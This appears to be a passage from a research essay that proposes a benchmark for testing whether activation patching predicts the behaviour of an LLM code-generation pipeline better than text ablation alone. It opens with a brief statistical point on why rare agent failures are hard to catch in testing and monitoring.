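Rare failures are easy to miss in testing and hard to monitor. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 100 test runs. A monitor could check every run, but with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, about ten of every eleven warnings would be false even if it caught every failure. Training the monitor may also require examples of the rare failure, unless it detects departures from successful runs, as Naagarajan and Streif's method does.

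According to the web-agent study, *Understanding LLM Agents Requires a Chain of Attribution* (Aghzal et al., 2026) argues that explaining agents requires several levels of attribution, combining behavioural analysis with methods that look inside the model, because agents fail over long runs and through several components. The earlier procedure for the running example combines the two approaches, with text edits first and patching afterwards.

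Dividing the work this way is reasonable, since each method can show something the other can't. It is less clear that combining them would predict a pipeline's behaviour better than using the same resources for ablation alone. The web-agent study concentrates on internal methods and finds only a partial explanation, which shows the limits of using those methods alone but doesn't measure what they add to ablation.

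### A fair test

No published study appears to have traced a complete generate-filter-implement chain through activations. Aghzal and colleagues write that such work on agents has been confined to toy environments or static settings and has no benchmark. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) calls for benchmarks that record which components of a run mattered and evaluate every method the same way. A test for pipelines could do the same.

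The test would use 50 slow scripts and one open-weight model for all three stages. Its designers would plant some details that the stages should use and others that they should ignore.

| Planted detail | Example | Expected effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Used | A memory warning in the several-cores idea | Removing it changes stage two's choice |
| Ignored | The name of the colleague who suggested an idea | Changing it has no effect |
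| Repeated | Caching advice in both the chosen idea and a comment in the script | Removing one copy has no effect, but removing both does |
| Unnecessary | The caching idea, for a script where stage three would cache anyway | Removing it has no effect, but replacing it with another idea may |

The designers can't be sure in advance which details the model will use, so a referee would run the edits and classify each detail from the results. The analysts would not see these results.

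Two copies of the same AI agent would then study each pipeline, with the same instructions and the same computing budget, which would cover training probes and failed attempts. Both could read every prompt and output, edit the text, rerun any stage and use token probabilities, but only one could also read and patch activations. If the other had no token probabilities, a gain from the probabilities could be mistaken for a gain from activations.

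After the analysts finish their experiments, the referee would show them 12 new edits per script, including new wordings and combinations of changes. For each edit, an analyst would predict the share of programs that contain a cache. Let $q$ be the prediction, $\theta$ the true share, and $\hat\theta$ the share that the referee measures in $m$ new runs. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-\hat\theta)^2\big] = (q-\theta)^2 + \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}.$$

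The last term comes from the referee's sampling and is the same for both analysts, so it cancels when the referee subtracts one average error from the other. With $m = 100$, scoring all the edits takes $50 \times 12 \times 100 = 60{,}000$ runs. The referee only has to check whether the code contains a cache and doesn't need to time the code.

The test also needs simpler predictors for comparison:

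- One always predicts that the edit will have no effect.
- Another reads the recorded run but performs no experiments, like CHIVE's transcript-only predictor.
- A text classifier learns from the results of the ablation analyst's edits.
- A placebo analyst has the same tools as the activation analyst, but the activation results come from a different script. Any advantage it has over the ablation analyst can't come from the content of the activations.

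Suppose a worthwhile gain is a fall of 0.02 in the average squared error, for example from 0.04 to 0.02. This would reduce a typical error from 20 to 14 percentage points. If the difference between the analysts has a standard deviation of 0.05 across scripts, an 80 percent chance of detecting such a gain requires

$$(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{0.05}{0.02}\right)^2 = 49 \text{ scripts}.$$

The standard deviation is a guess, and a small pilot should replace it before the main test.

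With 50 scripts, the 95 percent interval would extend about 0.014 on either side of the measured gain. A gain above 0.014 would favour activations, provided the analyst also clearly beat the placebo. A gain below 0.006 would favour ablation alone, because the interval would exclude a worthwhile improvement. Anything in between would be inconclusive. If the transcript reader matched both analysts, neither set of experiments would have been worth running on these edits.

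The designers should repeat the test with budgets of 50, 200 and 800 pipeline runs per script. An advantage that appears at 50 runs and disappears at 800 would mean that using activations reduces the number of runs needed but uncovers nothing about these edits that ablation would miss. If the advantage remains at 800, the results for each kind of planted detail would show where it comes from. For example, an advantage only on repeated details would suggest that activations help find redundant sources.
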